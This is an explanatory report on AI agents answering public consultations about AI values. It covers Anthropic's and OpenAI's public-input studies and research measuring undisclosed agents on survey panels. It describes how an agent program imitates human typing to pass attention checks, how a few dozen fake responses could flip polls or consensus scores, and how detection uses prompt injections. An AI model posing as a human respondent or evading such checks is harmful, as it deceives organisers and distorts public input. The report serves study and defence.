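# AI agents as stand-ins for people in public consultations on AI values

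## How AI developers ask the public, and what they assume about who answers

AI developers write down how they want their models to behave and then train the models to follow what they wrote. Anthropic calls the document for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Since 2023, some developers and non-profits have also asked members of the public what such rules should contain. A *public input process* is any organised effort to collect people's views on how AI systems should behave, for use in setting that behaviour. It can be a survey, a vote on short statements, a live discussion or a round of invited meetings.

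These processes assume that each answer comes from one real person who thought about the question and gave their own view. AI agents make that assumption unsafe. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as filling in a survey or joining a discussion, without a human directing each step. A participant can have an agent answer the questionnaire, and one operator can run many agents under different names, possibly without the organiser knowing. The damage depends on how the process uses the answers and what its organisers check about the people who give them.

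### Collective Constitutional AI

The most fully documented process dates from 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public participation in technology decisions, and Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans how a chatbot should behave, then trained a large language model on the answers. At the time, CIP thought this might be among the first cases of ordinary people jointly and deliberately steering such a model.

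For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, PureSpectrum. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers could not match it by race because they relied on the company's demographic tools. They asked whether people had read news about generative AI or talked about it with family and friends, and turned away those with no familiarity at all, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They collected no names and identified participants only by a random ID. In the main text, they describe no check of their own on whether the person answering was the one in the panel's records, or on how that person arrived at an answer.

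Participants gave their views through Polis, an online tool for mapping the opinions of large groups. They saw one short statement at a time and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". They could also write statements for the others to vote on. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements themselves, because people in pilots without examples were confused and made off-topic proposals. They also changed the tool to require 30 votes from a participant before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The 1,002 participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. The paper gives an average of 34, but that is the number of votes per statement.

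Moderators then removed statements that were duplicate, meaningless, hateful, irrelevant or too garbled to understand, and rewrote others where they could. For example, they expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users. They also dropped a proposal that the AI report illegal activity, because a written principle cannot give a model the means to do so. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

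Polis then grouped participants by how they voted. It used principal components analysis, a statistical method, to reduce each person's record of agreements and disagreements to a point on a two-dimensional map, so that people who voted alike were close together. A clustering method called k-means then divided the map into opinion groups, in this case two, with 708 and 386 members.

The groups matter because of the score that decided which statements survived. *Group-aware consensus* (GAC) multiplies a statement's estimated rates of agreement across the opinion groups:

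GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Here s is the statement, and each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with it. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose that 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agree with a statement. With groups of the sizes found here, about 76% of all participants agree, yet the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The measure is designed so that a strongly dissenting minority can keep a statement from scoring well. It also gives each vote in a small group more influence on the score, which someone who controls many accounts could exploit.

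Anthropic had to choose a cutoff for consensus, since there is no natural threshold. Its existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the public's highest-ranked statements until it had 95 ideas from them as well. It wanted a text of similar length and density, partly so that its training methods would work unmodified and partly so that it could compare the two resulting models. The last statement included scored 0.723, which with two groups means roughly 85% agreement in each. The median score was 0.70, so for statements near the median, a few percentage points of agreement in one group decided whether they became rules.

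The team merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction for choosing between responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses instructions in this form. A model compares two responses according to a principle, and its choices serve as training data. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the principles from the public, represented by a panel of a thousand people, and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and language understanding, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

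### Ranking responses: OpenAI's study of 2025

OpenAI asked people to judge examples and derived rules from their judgements. *Collective alignment* (2025) covers about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their native language. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal behaviour is a matter of opinion. Every prompt came with four responses, three that OpenAI had generated to span a range of realistic views and one from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the responses, explained their rankings in writing, scored a set of ready-made criteria and added their own.

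To compare these rankings with its own rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same four responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influences how it interprets the Spec.

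OpenAI turned disagreements into draft amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote the proposals, and a reasoning model then judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. In an internal review, staff then weighed the drafts against safety policy, product plans and risks that don't show up in any single prompt, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and set the rest aside. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

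The written reasons were important to this design, and they are also the part a chatbot can most easily produce. If many participants had let a chatbot do the ranking too, the 80% figure would partly measure how far one language model agrees with another. Nothing in the published account suggests that this happened, but OpenAI does not say in it where it found participants or describe any check that they wrote their own explanations.

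### Discussions, open and invited

CIP has gone on to run Global Dialogues, a series of rounds asking people around the world about AI. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, CIP announced a round on agents, asking how far people would trust an agent to act for them and how they would trade convenience and speed against privacy and oversight. CIP reports that in Asia high trust in AI companies (31.9%) goes with lower trust in government, while in Europe the pattern is reversed. This comparison holds only if the people in the Asian sample really live in Asia. In the announcement, CIP does not explain how it recruits or checks participants.

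CIP developed that round with the Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum, which brings together Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and companies including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. The Forum favours live discussion, and the Stanford lab is known for deliberative polling, in which a sample of the population answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, puts questions to experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Organisers then look at how opinions changed. CIP promised to issue a call for participants and publish the findings, but did not say how the organisers would select or verify the people who came forward. It also said that the line between an agent "acting for you" and one "acting as you" will blur. CIP was referring to agents in everyday use, but the remark applies equally to the Forum's own participants.

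Anthropic has also consulted people it selects itself. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes a first round of dialogues, in 2026, with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. They discussed moral formation, or what it means for an AI system to be good and how character becomes firm enough to hold under pressure. Anthropic hopes the conversations might inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests for. It plans to consult legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

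Participants in these meetings have influence through their ideas rather than through votes. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character described how a mentor can serve as an outside conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, although Anthropic has not yet separated the effect of the reminder from that of simply pausing. Researchers can test a suggestion like this no matter who made it, but they have no such check on a vote, whose value depends entirely on who cast it.

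### Public input in the current rulebooks

Anthropic's current constitution dates from January 2026, and there is no sign that it drew on open public input. While writing it, Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and it expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges external reviewers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen named reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. The form of the text would also make the 2023 exercise harder to repeat. Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, so one-sentence statements from the public fitted into it after light rewording. The new one is a continuous explanation of more than 35,000 tokens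 (words or pieces of words), and a ranking of popular one-sentence statements would fit into it less easily.

The link is stronger at OpenAI, though indirect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how any employee can propose changes and a group from across the company approves the final text. The company writes that many changes since the first version in 2024 have come from public feedback, through feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate attempts to gather democratic input. The 2025 study is presumably one of those attempts.

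OpenAI then released a larger revision on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a document reorganised around five values, so that models can judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. Press coverage mentions no new public exercise behind the rewrite. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec itself and will keep improving it from research, real-world use and feedback. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is now asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck in the published version. Some of the earlier public input may well survive in the new text, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged them similar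 in philosophy and in practice.

### Five conditions on an answer

The assumption that each answer comes from a real person depends on five separate conditions, and a consultation can meet some of them but not others.

*Uniqueness* means that each participant record belongs to a different living person from the intended population. It fails when one person has two accounts, a program has an account, or someone abroad passes for a US adult. Even in a careful project, records can be hard to match to people. Huang and colleagues show two opinion groups that total 1,094 participants, 92 more than their sample of 1,002. The reason may well be harmless, such as unfinished sessions that the final count left out, but an outsider who has only random IDs cannot tell whether it is.

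A record can belong to a real and unique person and still contain someone else's opinion. *Authorship* is the condition that the answer expresses that person's own judgement. A panel member who asks a chatbot which of four responses is best and clicks on that one violates this condition, even if the chatbot correctly guessed what they would have chosen. Under a similar principle in OpenAI's new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model may help users reflect but should not treat its forecast of what a user might decide as a decision already made.

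The *reflection* condition requires the person to consider information and reasons before answering. Someone who votes on 30 statements in two minutes has expressed their own views, but those votes are a poor guide to how AI should behave. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants wrote and voted without any discussion, which might have produced a more reflective public voice. OpenAI's participants had to give reasons, but they judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and OpenAI concludes that deeper methods with more time for deliberation are necessary.

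Surveys can tolerate a good deal of individual error because mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out. This requires *independence*, meaning that participants' errors do not share a common source. If 300 out of 1,000 participants consult the same chatbot, any slant in its advice enters the result 300 times, even if all 300 are real, thoughtful and honest people. The effective sample is then much smaller than the organiser believes.

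The last condition, *sincerity*, holds when the answer is the person's view and not a tactical misstatement of it. Participants in the Anthropic experiment had a reason to care about the outcome, since they were told that their input would become rules for training a chatbot. But because only 95 ideas could be included, a participant could help a favourite by voting against popular rivals that they in fact accepted. There is no evidence that anyone did so in 2023. Few people would make the effort to work out such a tactic for a paid survey, but an agent could do it for them.

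The table sets the processes against the conditions. "Assumed" means that the organisers describe no measure to secure the condition.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 study | Global Dialogues and the Forum | Anthropic's dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Left to the panel company | Assumed | Assumed | Largely secured: hosts know their guests |
| Authorship | Assumed | Assumed, though written reasons give something to examine | Assumed; harder to fake in live discussion | Largely secured in conversation |
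| Reflection | Weak: 30 votes before writing, no discussion | Partial: reasons required, no trade-offs | The main aim of the Forum's type of method | Secured by the choice of guests and subject |
| Independence | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Not tested; many traditions at the table |
| Sincerity | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

Anthropic's dialogues are the best protected against undisclosed agents because the company chose its guests, but for the same reason they cannot show what the public at large wants. The two large surveys reached a far wider range of people, but they relied on remote participants whom the organisers never met, and researchers have since found undisclosed agents among the respondents of commercial survey panels. An open request for comments, such as the one OpenAI made in October 2026, has the least protection. It does not use a sample, and unless the company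 checks who is writing, one determined person with a few agents can submit comments that appear to come from many people.

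## Kinds of AI involvement in a participant's answer

An organiser who learns that AI was involved in a response still knows very little about how it was produced. The participant may have used a chatbot to correct their spelling, or AI may have generated the whole response without a human participant.

In *agent-proxied participation*, an AI agent contributes to a consultation under one person's authority. The contribution can be a vote, a written answer or an argument in a discussion. The agent must decide what the contribution says, not just type it in. The person must also have authorised the agent to speak for them, which makes it a *delegated agent*. An agent told only to finish a survey and collect the fee does not qualify, because the person has given it no view to represent.

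There must also be exactly one such person. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) allows an agent's principal, the party it acts for, to be a group. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent could speak for a viewpoint such as libertarianism. Such an agent may be useful in a debate, but a process that counts people cannot count a viewpoint as one of them.

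### Neighbouring cases

An *assisted answer* is one that a participant drafts or edits with AI while deciding for themselves what it will contain. Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), classify such help by how much the AI changes a message, from correcting its spelling to writing an entirely new text, and by how far the AI works without the sender's supervision. Supervision alone does not make an answer assisted, since a participant who copies out a chatbot's opinion by hand supervises all of the writing but contributes none of the content.

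Most AI use in dealings with government appears to be for drafting. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 surges in demand, some of them in public consultations, that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. In almost all of them, people submitted AI-written text and did the rest by hand. Agents that navigated websites on their own were not yet evident, but some may have gone unnoticed. Loosemore (2026) warns managers of public services in *Know Your Agent* that an agent working in a person's own browser can look exactly like that person.

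Assisted answers can still overwhelm an organiser. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) describes how a go-kart track in Sydney, at risk of losing its lease, appealed to its followers on social media. With help from AI, the followers sent the council 3,682 submissions, when the previous record for a development application was 800. The submissions totalled 345,000 words, an average of under 100 words each. The supporters were apparently real, and almost all of them wanted the track to stay.

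An *undisclosed agent that completes surveys for pay* has an owner, but the owner wants the fee, and the answers only need to pass the quality checks. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is, partly because they use "AI contamination" for several different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, a letter answering the political scientist Sean Westwood's warning about online surveys, distinguish three:

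- *LLM-assisted responding*: a human uses a large language model (LLM) to help with answers, typically open-ended ones.
- *Simple agentic survey completion*: a human gives an agent a link, and the agent fills in the survey.
- *Ecosystem-embedded autonomous agentic survey completion*: an agent operates inside a managed panel and takes surveys there with no human involvement. It also has to build up a credible account history and avoid the signals that panels use to detect coordinated activity.

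The letter's main point is that an agent's success in a single survey does not show that it could last in a panel. This point is sound, although two of the letter's writers have an interest in the matter, because one works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected the letter in May 2026.

The letter's categories are based on how much the human does. They leave out whose view the answer expresses, which is important in a public input process. One panel member might brief an agent carefully on their opinions before giving it the link, while another gives it only the link. Both count as simple agentic completion and look the same to the organiser, but only the member who briefed the agent is taking part by proxy.

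A *simulated respondent* does not represent any actual person. The company Aaru produced a "synthetic poll" by questioning programs that simulate people from demographic and other data, according to 50+1 (2026), which collects opinion polls but leaves out synthetic ones. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) wants to keep the word "poll" for data that come mainly from humans. In March 2026 it proposed to its members a revision of *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) that would no longer count AI-generated responses as coming from participants and would require researchers to label them. An AAPOR task force sees particularly serious risks in using synthetic responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, 2026).

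AAPOR's proposed wording allows a parent, guardian "or other proxy" to provide information for a participant, but it excludes responses generated by AI, such as those from digital twins (AI models of individual people). A delegated agent's answer would therefore seem to need an AI label even if it exactly matched the opinion of the person it represents.

An *AI mediator* uses what people say to write a summary or a statement they might all accept. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and Evans ask whether mediators could ease the trade-offs between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality. Participants still supply their own answers, but a mediator that misstates those answers can spoil the result even when every participant met all five conditions.

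A *false identity* is one of several participant accounts that a single actor controls. People can create false identities without AI, but AI makes it easy. Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* that the UK health department classified 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation as fraudulent and automatically generated.

One process can involve several of these kinds. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people work on a budget for AI safety in different ways. In one, participants argued their own case in a discussion with four simulated respondents, which were agents playing invented people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them. An AI "Policy Writer" acted as mediator and drafted the group's policy.

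The table shows which of the five conditions each kind threatens.

| | Uniqueness | Authorship | Reflection | Independence | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-proxied participation | Safe if each agent belongs to one verified person | Threatened: the agent settles the content | Threatened: the person may never see the question | Threatened: many agents run on the same few models | Threatened: a person can tell their agent to exaggerate |
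| Assisted answer | Safe | Depends on how much the AI changes | Can fall or rise | Threatened if many people use the same chatbot | Mostly safe |
| Undisclosed agent working for pay | Threatened: one owner can run many | Fails | Fails | Threatened | Fails: the answers are there to pass checks |
| Simulated respondent | Fails: no person exists | Fails | Fails | Threatened | No view to report |
| AI mediator | Safe | Safe in the answers, threatened in the summary | Can rise | Threatened if participants revise their views after reading its text | Mostly safe |
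| False identity | Fails by definition | At most one account gives its owner's view | Usually fails | Fails: one source, many records | Threatened |

Identity checks help most against false identities and agents that work for pay. They do little about delegated agents, because each one acts for a real, eligible person.

### From "deliberationware" to "augmented democracy"

The idea of software that takes part in politics on people's behalf is older than the technology. Anthis and colleagues trace it from work on "e-democracy" in 2005 through "deliberationware" in 2007 to "augmented democracy" in 2019.

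Deliberationware is the most futuristic of eight scenarios in Hilbert's *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory* (2007). An unlimited number of citizens give their opinions, software agents feed these into a central system, and "value-neutral" programs resolve the remaining contradictions until a common will emerges. Hilbert describes this as happening "without the need for delegation or representation", which makes deliberationware closer to an AI mediator than to a personal proxy. He also saw a weakness in the idea, since everything depends on the software's design.

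The idea of a personal proxy comes from César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning and first proposed augmented democracy in January 2018. *Augmented Democracy*, the set of questions and answers that accompanies his TED talk, starts from the observation that online direct democracy has failed to attract people. Chile's Senador Virtual had let citizens vote on bills for more than a decade, yet each bill drew only a few thousand votes. Hidalgo concluded that people lack time and attention, and that better communication technology would not help.

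Hidalgo's remedy was a *digital twin*, a personal software representative that predicts how its user would vote on each bill. It would learn from questionnaires, from the user's corrections and, if the user agreed, from reading and shopping habits. Users would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could change it at any time. He contrasted this with Sam, a "virtual politician" in New Zealand designed to learn the preferences of the population as a whole.

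Hidalgo proposed using the twins only in unofficial experiments, where their predictions would have no force and each user's predictions would stay private. He thought the technology was not ready, and guessed that some version of the idea might seem obvious to young adults in 30 to 40 years. Swissinfo reports that Gersbach and Martinelli have since proposed "Digital Twin Citizens" for direct democracies such as Switzerland. By May 2026, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) had described, in *HABERMOLT*, a working public platform on which agents interview their users and then deliberate for them.

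### Hard cases

One way to classify a borderline case is to ask whether the answer would have changed if the person had held a different view on that particular question.

A disabled participant might use an agent to open the form, read out each question and type what they dictate. If their opinion changed, the answer would change with it. The agent handles the form but doesn't decide the content, so this is not agent-proxied participation, and it threatens the five conditions no more than using a keyboard would. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five roles that a user can have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The person dictating is an operator because they are in charge throughout. A filter that blocked automated typing would exclude this person but admit a participant who copies out a chatbot's opinion by hand.

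Someone who approves an agent's draft after two seconds is an approver, the role for which Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping". A person can read about eight words in that time. That may be enough to check the agent's vote on "AI should be respectful" and stop it if it is wrong, but not to check a paragraph of reasons of the kind OpenAI asked for in 2025. The person authorises such a paragraph by clicking, but the agent decided what it says, so this is agent-proxied participation even if the person thinks of the answer as their own. The approval would mean more if the agent had first asked what the person thought and drafted from that, which would also have made the person a consultant.

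If someone's agent votes on 200 questions they never saw, that is agent-proxied participation under a general authority. This is close to what Hidalgo had in mind, and it is already possible on Habermolt, where users need not know about most of the deliberations their agents join. The person's opinions can affect the votes only through what the agent has already recorded about the person. On any question the person has never considered, the agent is predicting a view that does not yet exist, and the reflection condition fails for all 200 questions.

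People may have good reasons to want this. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that democracy ideally combines participation with delegation, and that citizens need some choice between the two. But an organiser who presents the 200 votes as considered opinions misdescribes them.

If a family shares one agent, the kind of involvement depends on who authorised what. If four adults each tell the agent their own views and it submits four responses, each response is agent-proxied participation, although the agent may mix one person's views into another's answers. If the agent instead submits a single response for the household, that response can't be attributed to any one person, and the family is undercounted. If one parent gives all the instructions and the agent submits four responses, that parent is using false identities, even though the names belong to real people.

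### Declared agents and faithful agents

None of these classifications depends on whether the organiser knows about the agent. That knowledge also doesn't determine *fidelity*, which is how closely an agent's statements and votes match those its person would have given.

A declared agent can still misrepresent the person it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a scheme that lets a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that it has permission for what it is doing. An agent could pass all three checks and still vote against its person's opinion on every item. An agent can also go wrong without a serious malfunction. On Habermolt, the opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than those they wrote after interviewing their users on the topic.

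Loosemore would add a receipt so that people can see and challenge what an agent did in their name. This works well for a purchase, because the buyer has a reason to check it, but someone who did not want to answer 200 questions is unlikely to read a receipt for each answer.

An undisclosed agent can also be faithful. A panel member might secretly use an agent that has enough information about them to give every answer as they would have. The panel member has misled the organiser about how they answered, but the data are the same as if they had filled in the form themselves.

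Declaring that an agent answered is still useful, because the organiser can then count agents' answers separately and put the same questions directly to some of the people they represent. Software can prove that an agent has a person's permission, but only comparing its answers with the person's own can show whether it represented them faithfully.

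## Undisclosed agents in online surveys: how many, and how they are caught

An organiser can compare an agent's answers with its owner's only if they know an agent is answering, and in a paid survey the owner usually has a reason to hide it. Anthropic's 2023 consultation recruited through a commercial panel, and researchers have since tried to measure how often AI answers surveys on such panels. Their figures range from under 1% to over 80%, mostly because they studied different panels and counted different things.

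### A program that passes attention checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that a program could complete surveys on its own and pass as human on the standard checks. One part of the program reads the survey page and enters the answers, imitating how a person reads, moves the mouse and types. The other part is a language model, which was OpenAI's o4-mini in most tests. It receives a description of an invented person (age, gender, race, education, income and state) and a record of its previous answers. A general prompt of about 500 words instructs it to answer as that person would.

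Westwood tested the program on 20 attention checks, which are questions that catch people who aren't reading. He ran each one 300 times, with a new invented person each time. The program made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. He also tried *reverse shibboleths*, tasks that are easy for a language model but impossible for almost all people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. The program declined 97.7% of them. However, it named 74.8% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent.

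Westwood then calculated how few such respondents could change a poll's result. He used seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. A one-point lead in a poll of that size amounts to 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the trailing candidate would reverse it. Depending on the poll, between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed who was leading, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. An article from Dartmouth, his university, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, puts the cost at five cents per response.

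Westwood did not insert fake responses into a real poll, and he notes that an attacker would first need accounts on a panel and then need the panel to select them for the survey. He considers surveys with open enrolment the most exposed, and thinks that surveys that sample telephone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey with open enrolment that researchers advertised on social media in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 a week later, and suspected that AI had generated most of them.

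### The dispute over Westwood's result

Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom have ties to Prolific, object that Westwood's program was never tested against the defences that Prolific and its competitor CloudResearch use, such as long-term account records, device checks and searches for unusual patterns across many surveys. They also complain that nobody else can test the program because he withheld his code. There is good reason to withhold it, since fraudsters could use it as is, but outsiders therefore cannot verify the 99.8% figure.

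Other researchers thought Westwood had not gone far enough. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, examined the reaction times of 39 Prolific participants in an attention experiment. Several participants' times looked more like computer-generated random numbers than human data. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data alongside a similar experiment run offline and concluded that unusual reaction times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues then conceded, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that their markers could not show that bots were present. They still maintained that such studies are vulnerable to AI agents, and published videos of bots completing three standard experiments.

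Westwood and Samuel Frederick had answered the first of these letters with an audit of one platform that used typing speed and pasting to identify AI. They concluded that contamination was real and substantial. Rothschild and colleagues counter that the audit used none of the established methods for discouraging AI use, which would have lowered the rate. They also say it came without a questionnaire, a sampling protocol or an account of the analysis.

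The reaction-time episode shows that researchers can't tell whether an odd pattern comes from a bot or an unusual person without a comparison group of respondents known to be human.

### Twelve tests and a human baseline

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, started from such a group. They had 211 people take a survey in person, and gave the same survey to AI agents and to respondents on seven online platforms. It contained 12 tests of these types:

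- attention checks, and "trolling" questions about impossible events
- reverse shibboleths
- a question asking whether the respondent used AI
- tasks that require seeing or hearing something
- *prompt injections*, which are instructions that software can read but people can't see, asking for an unlikely answer
- records of how the respondent types and moves a slider, and reCAPTCHA, a service that scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot.

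A test is useful only if agents fail it and people pass, and seven of the 12 did not meet that standard. Some were so easy that fewer than 5% of agents failed them. Others were hard enough that more than 16% of the verified humans failed, so an organiser relying on one of them would have mistaken those people for bots.

The other five checks were the typing record, a reverse shibboleth in several parts, two prompt injections and reCAPTCHA. Zhang and colleagues treated a response as potential AI if it failed any of them. This rule flagged 5 of the 211 people tested in person (2.4%) and every response from three commercial agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus) given a simple prompt.

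Zhang and colleagues also tried harder cases. Their tests caught every response from six agents that independent experts had built without seeing the survey, and every response from the commercial agents when these worked alone from an extended version of Westwood's prompt. When a human helped the agents, the tests caught 96.7% of Manus's responses but only 66.7% of Atlas's, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered these figures. The study used Westwood's prompt but not his software, which imitates human typing, so it is unclear whether the typing test would have caught his original program.

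Failure rates on the seven platforms ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks that stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

The survey's last question asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. MTurk responses averaged 2.33, far above the 0.86 average for people tested in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and its difference from the in-person average was no longer statistically significant. An organiser who had not screened the MTurk sample would have reported that the public is much more accepting of this use of AI than it is.

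This question was especially likely to show a difference, because real people who had a chatbot write their answers would also tend to approve of doing so. But questions about acceptable uses of AI are the kind used in public consultations on AI values.

### From failure rates to a share of agents

A failure rate is not yet an estimate of how many respondents are agents, since some people fail the tests and some agents pass. The observed rate combines the two groups:

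observed rate = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Here the detection rate is the proportion of agents that fail, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of people who fail. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For Prolific, with a false-positive rate of 2.4%, the estimated share of agents is (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or about 3.7%, if the tests catch every agent. If they catch only 66.7% of agents, as they did with human-assisted Atlas, the estimate is (6.0 − 2.4) / (66.7 − 2.4), or about 5.6%. The table applies the same correction to all seven platforms.

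| Platform | Respondents | Failed at least one of five tests | Implied share, perfect detection | Implied share, 66.7% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% | 14.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% | 18.5% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% | 26.7% |
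| MTurk | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% | 60.0% |

The figures for Prolific are imprecise. Of 200 Prolific respondents, 12 failed, compared with 5 of 211 people tested in person, and the difference is not statistically significant. The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 7.5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a Prolific sample that contains no agents and with one in which 7% of respondents are agents. Prolific was the only platform whose failure rate did not differ significantly from that of the verified humans, but it also did not differ significantly from the rates for Verasight, Connect or Cint.

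The false-positive rate may also be wrong for people at home. Zhang and colleagues note that online respondents may look up answers or paste text, which people tested in person are less likely to do. If 5% of honest online respondents failed for such reasons, the implied share of agents on Prolific would drop to about 1%. The estimate also depends on the choice of tests. Nobody tested in person failed the typing test and every agent given a simple prompt did, but only 1.5% of Prolific respondents failed it. Most of the other failures in Prolific's 6.0% came from a single prompt injection.

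Even a share of 3.7% could affect a close decision. In the Anthropic experiment, a statement with 86% agreement in both opinion groups would have had a group-aware consensus score of about 0.74, just above the 0.723 of the last statement included. If 3.7% of each group had been agents that all voted against it, measured agreement would have fallen to about 83% and the score to 0.69, and the statement would have been left out. Owners who run agents for pay have no reason to coordinate their votes, but if they use the same model, the agents may well vote alike anyway.

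### Why the estimates differ so much

Two estimates for the same panel can differ because one counts surveys that software completed and the other counts people who used a chatbot. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for surveys completed by software in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and checked whether each survey was running in an automated environment. They detected agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and in 1% or less on every other platform. The MTurk agents looked more like scripted bots than language models because their answers were poor, whereas AI chatbots that the researchers ran on the survey for comparison did better than the human respondents on nearly all measures.

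Prolific paid for this research and built the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the paper's authors work for the company and a third used to advise it. In validation, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate on the project, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the project's claims because Prolific has not made the detector available to outside researchers.

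In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin looked for text written with a language model's help. They gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They estimated that under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk had used a language model, but they had no independent way to confirm this. They found nobody using an agent that operates a browser. They also found no sign of AI use among the 50 Prolific respondents they asked not to use it, but there were so few suspected cases to begin with that the drop could be chance. On MTurk, disabling copy and paste made the data worse.

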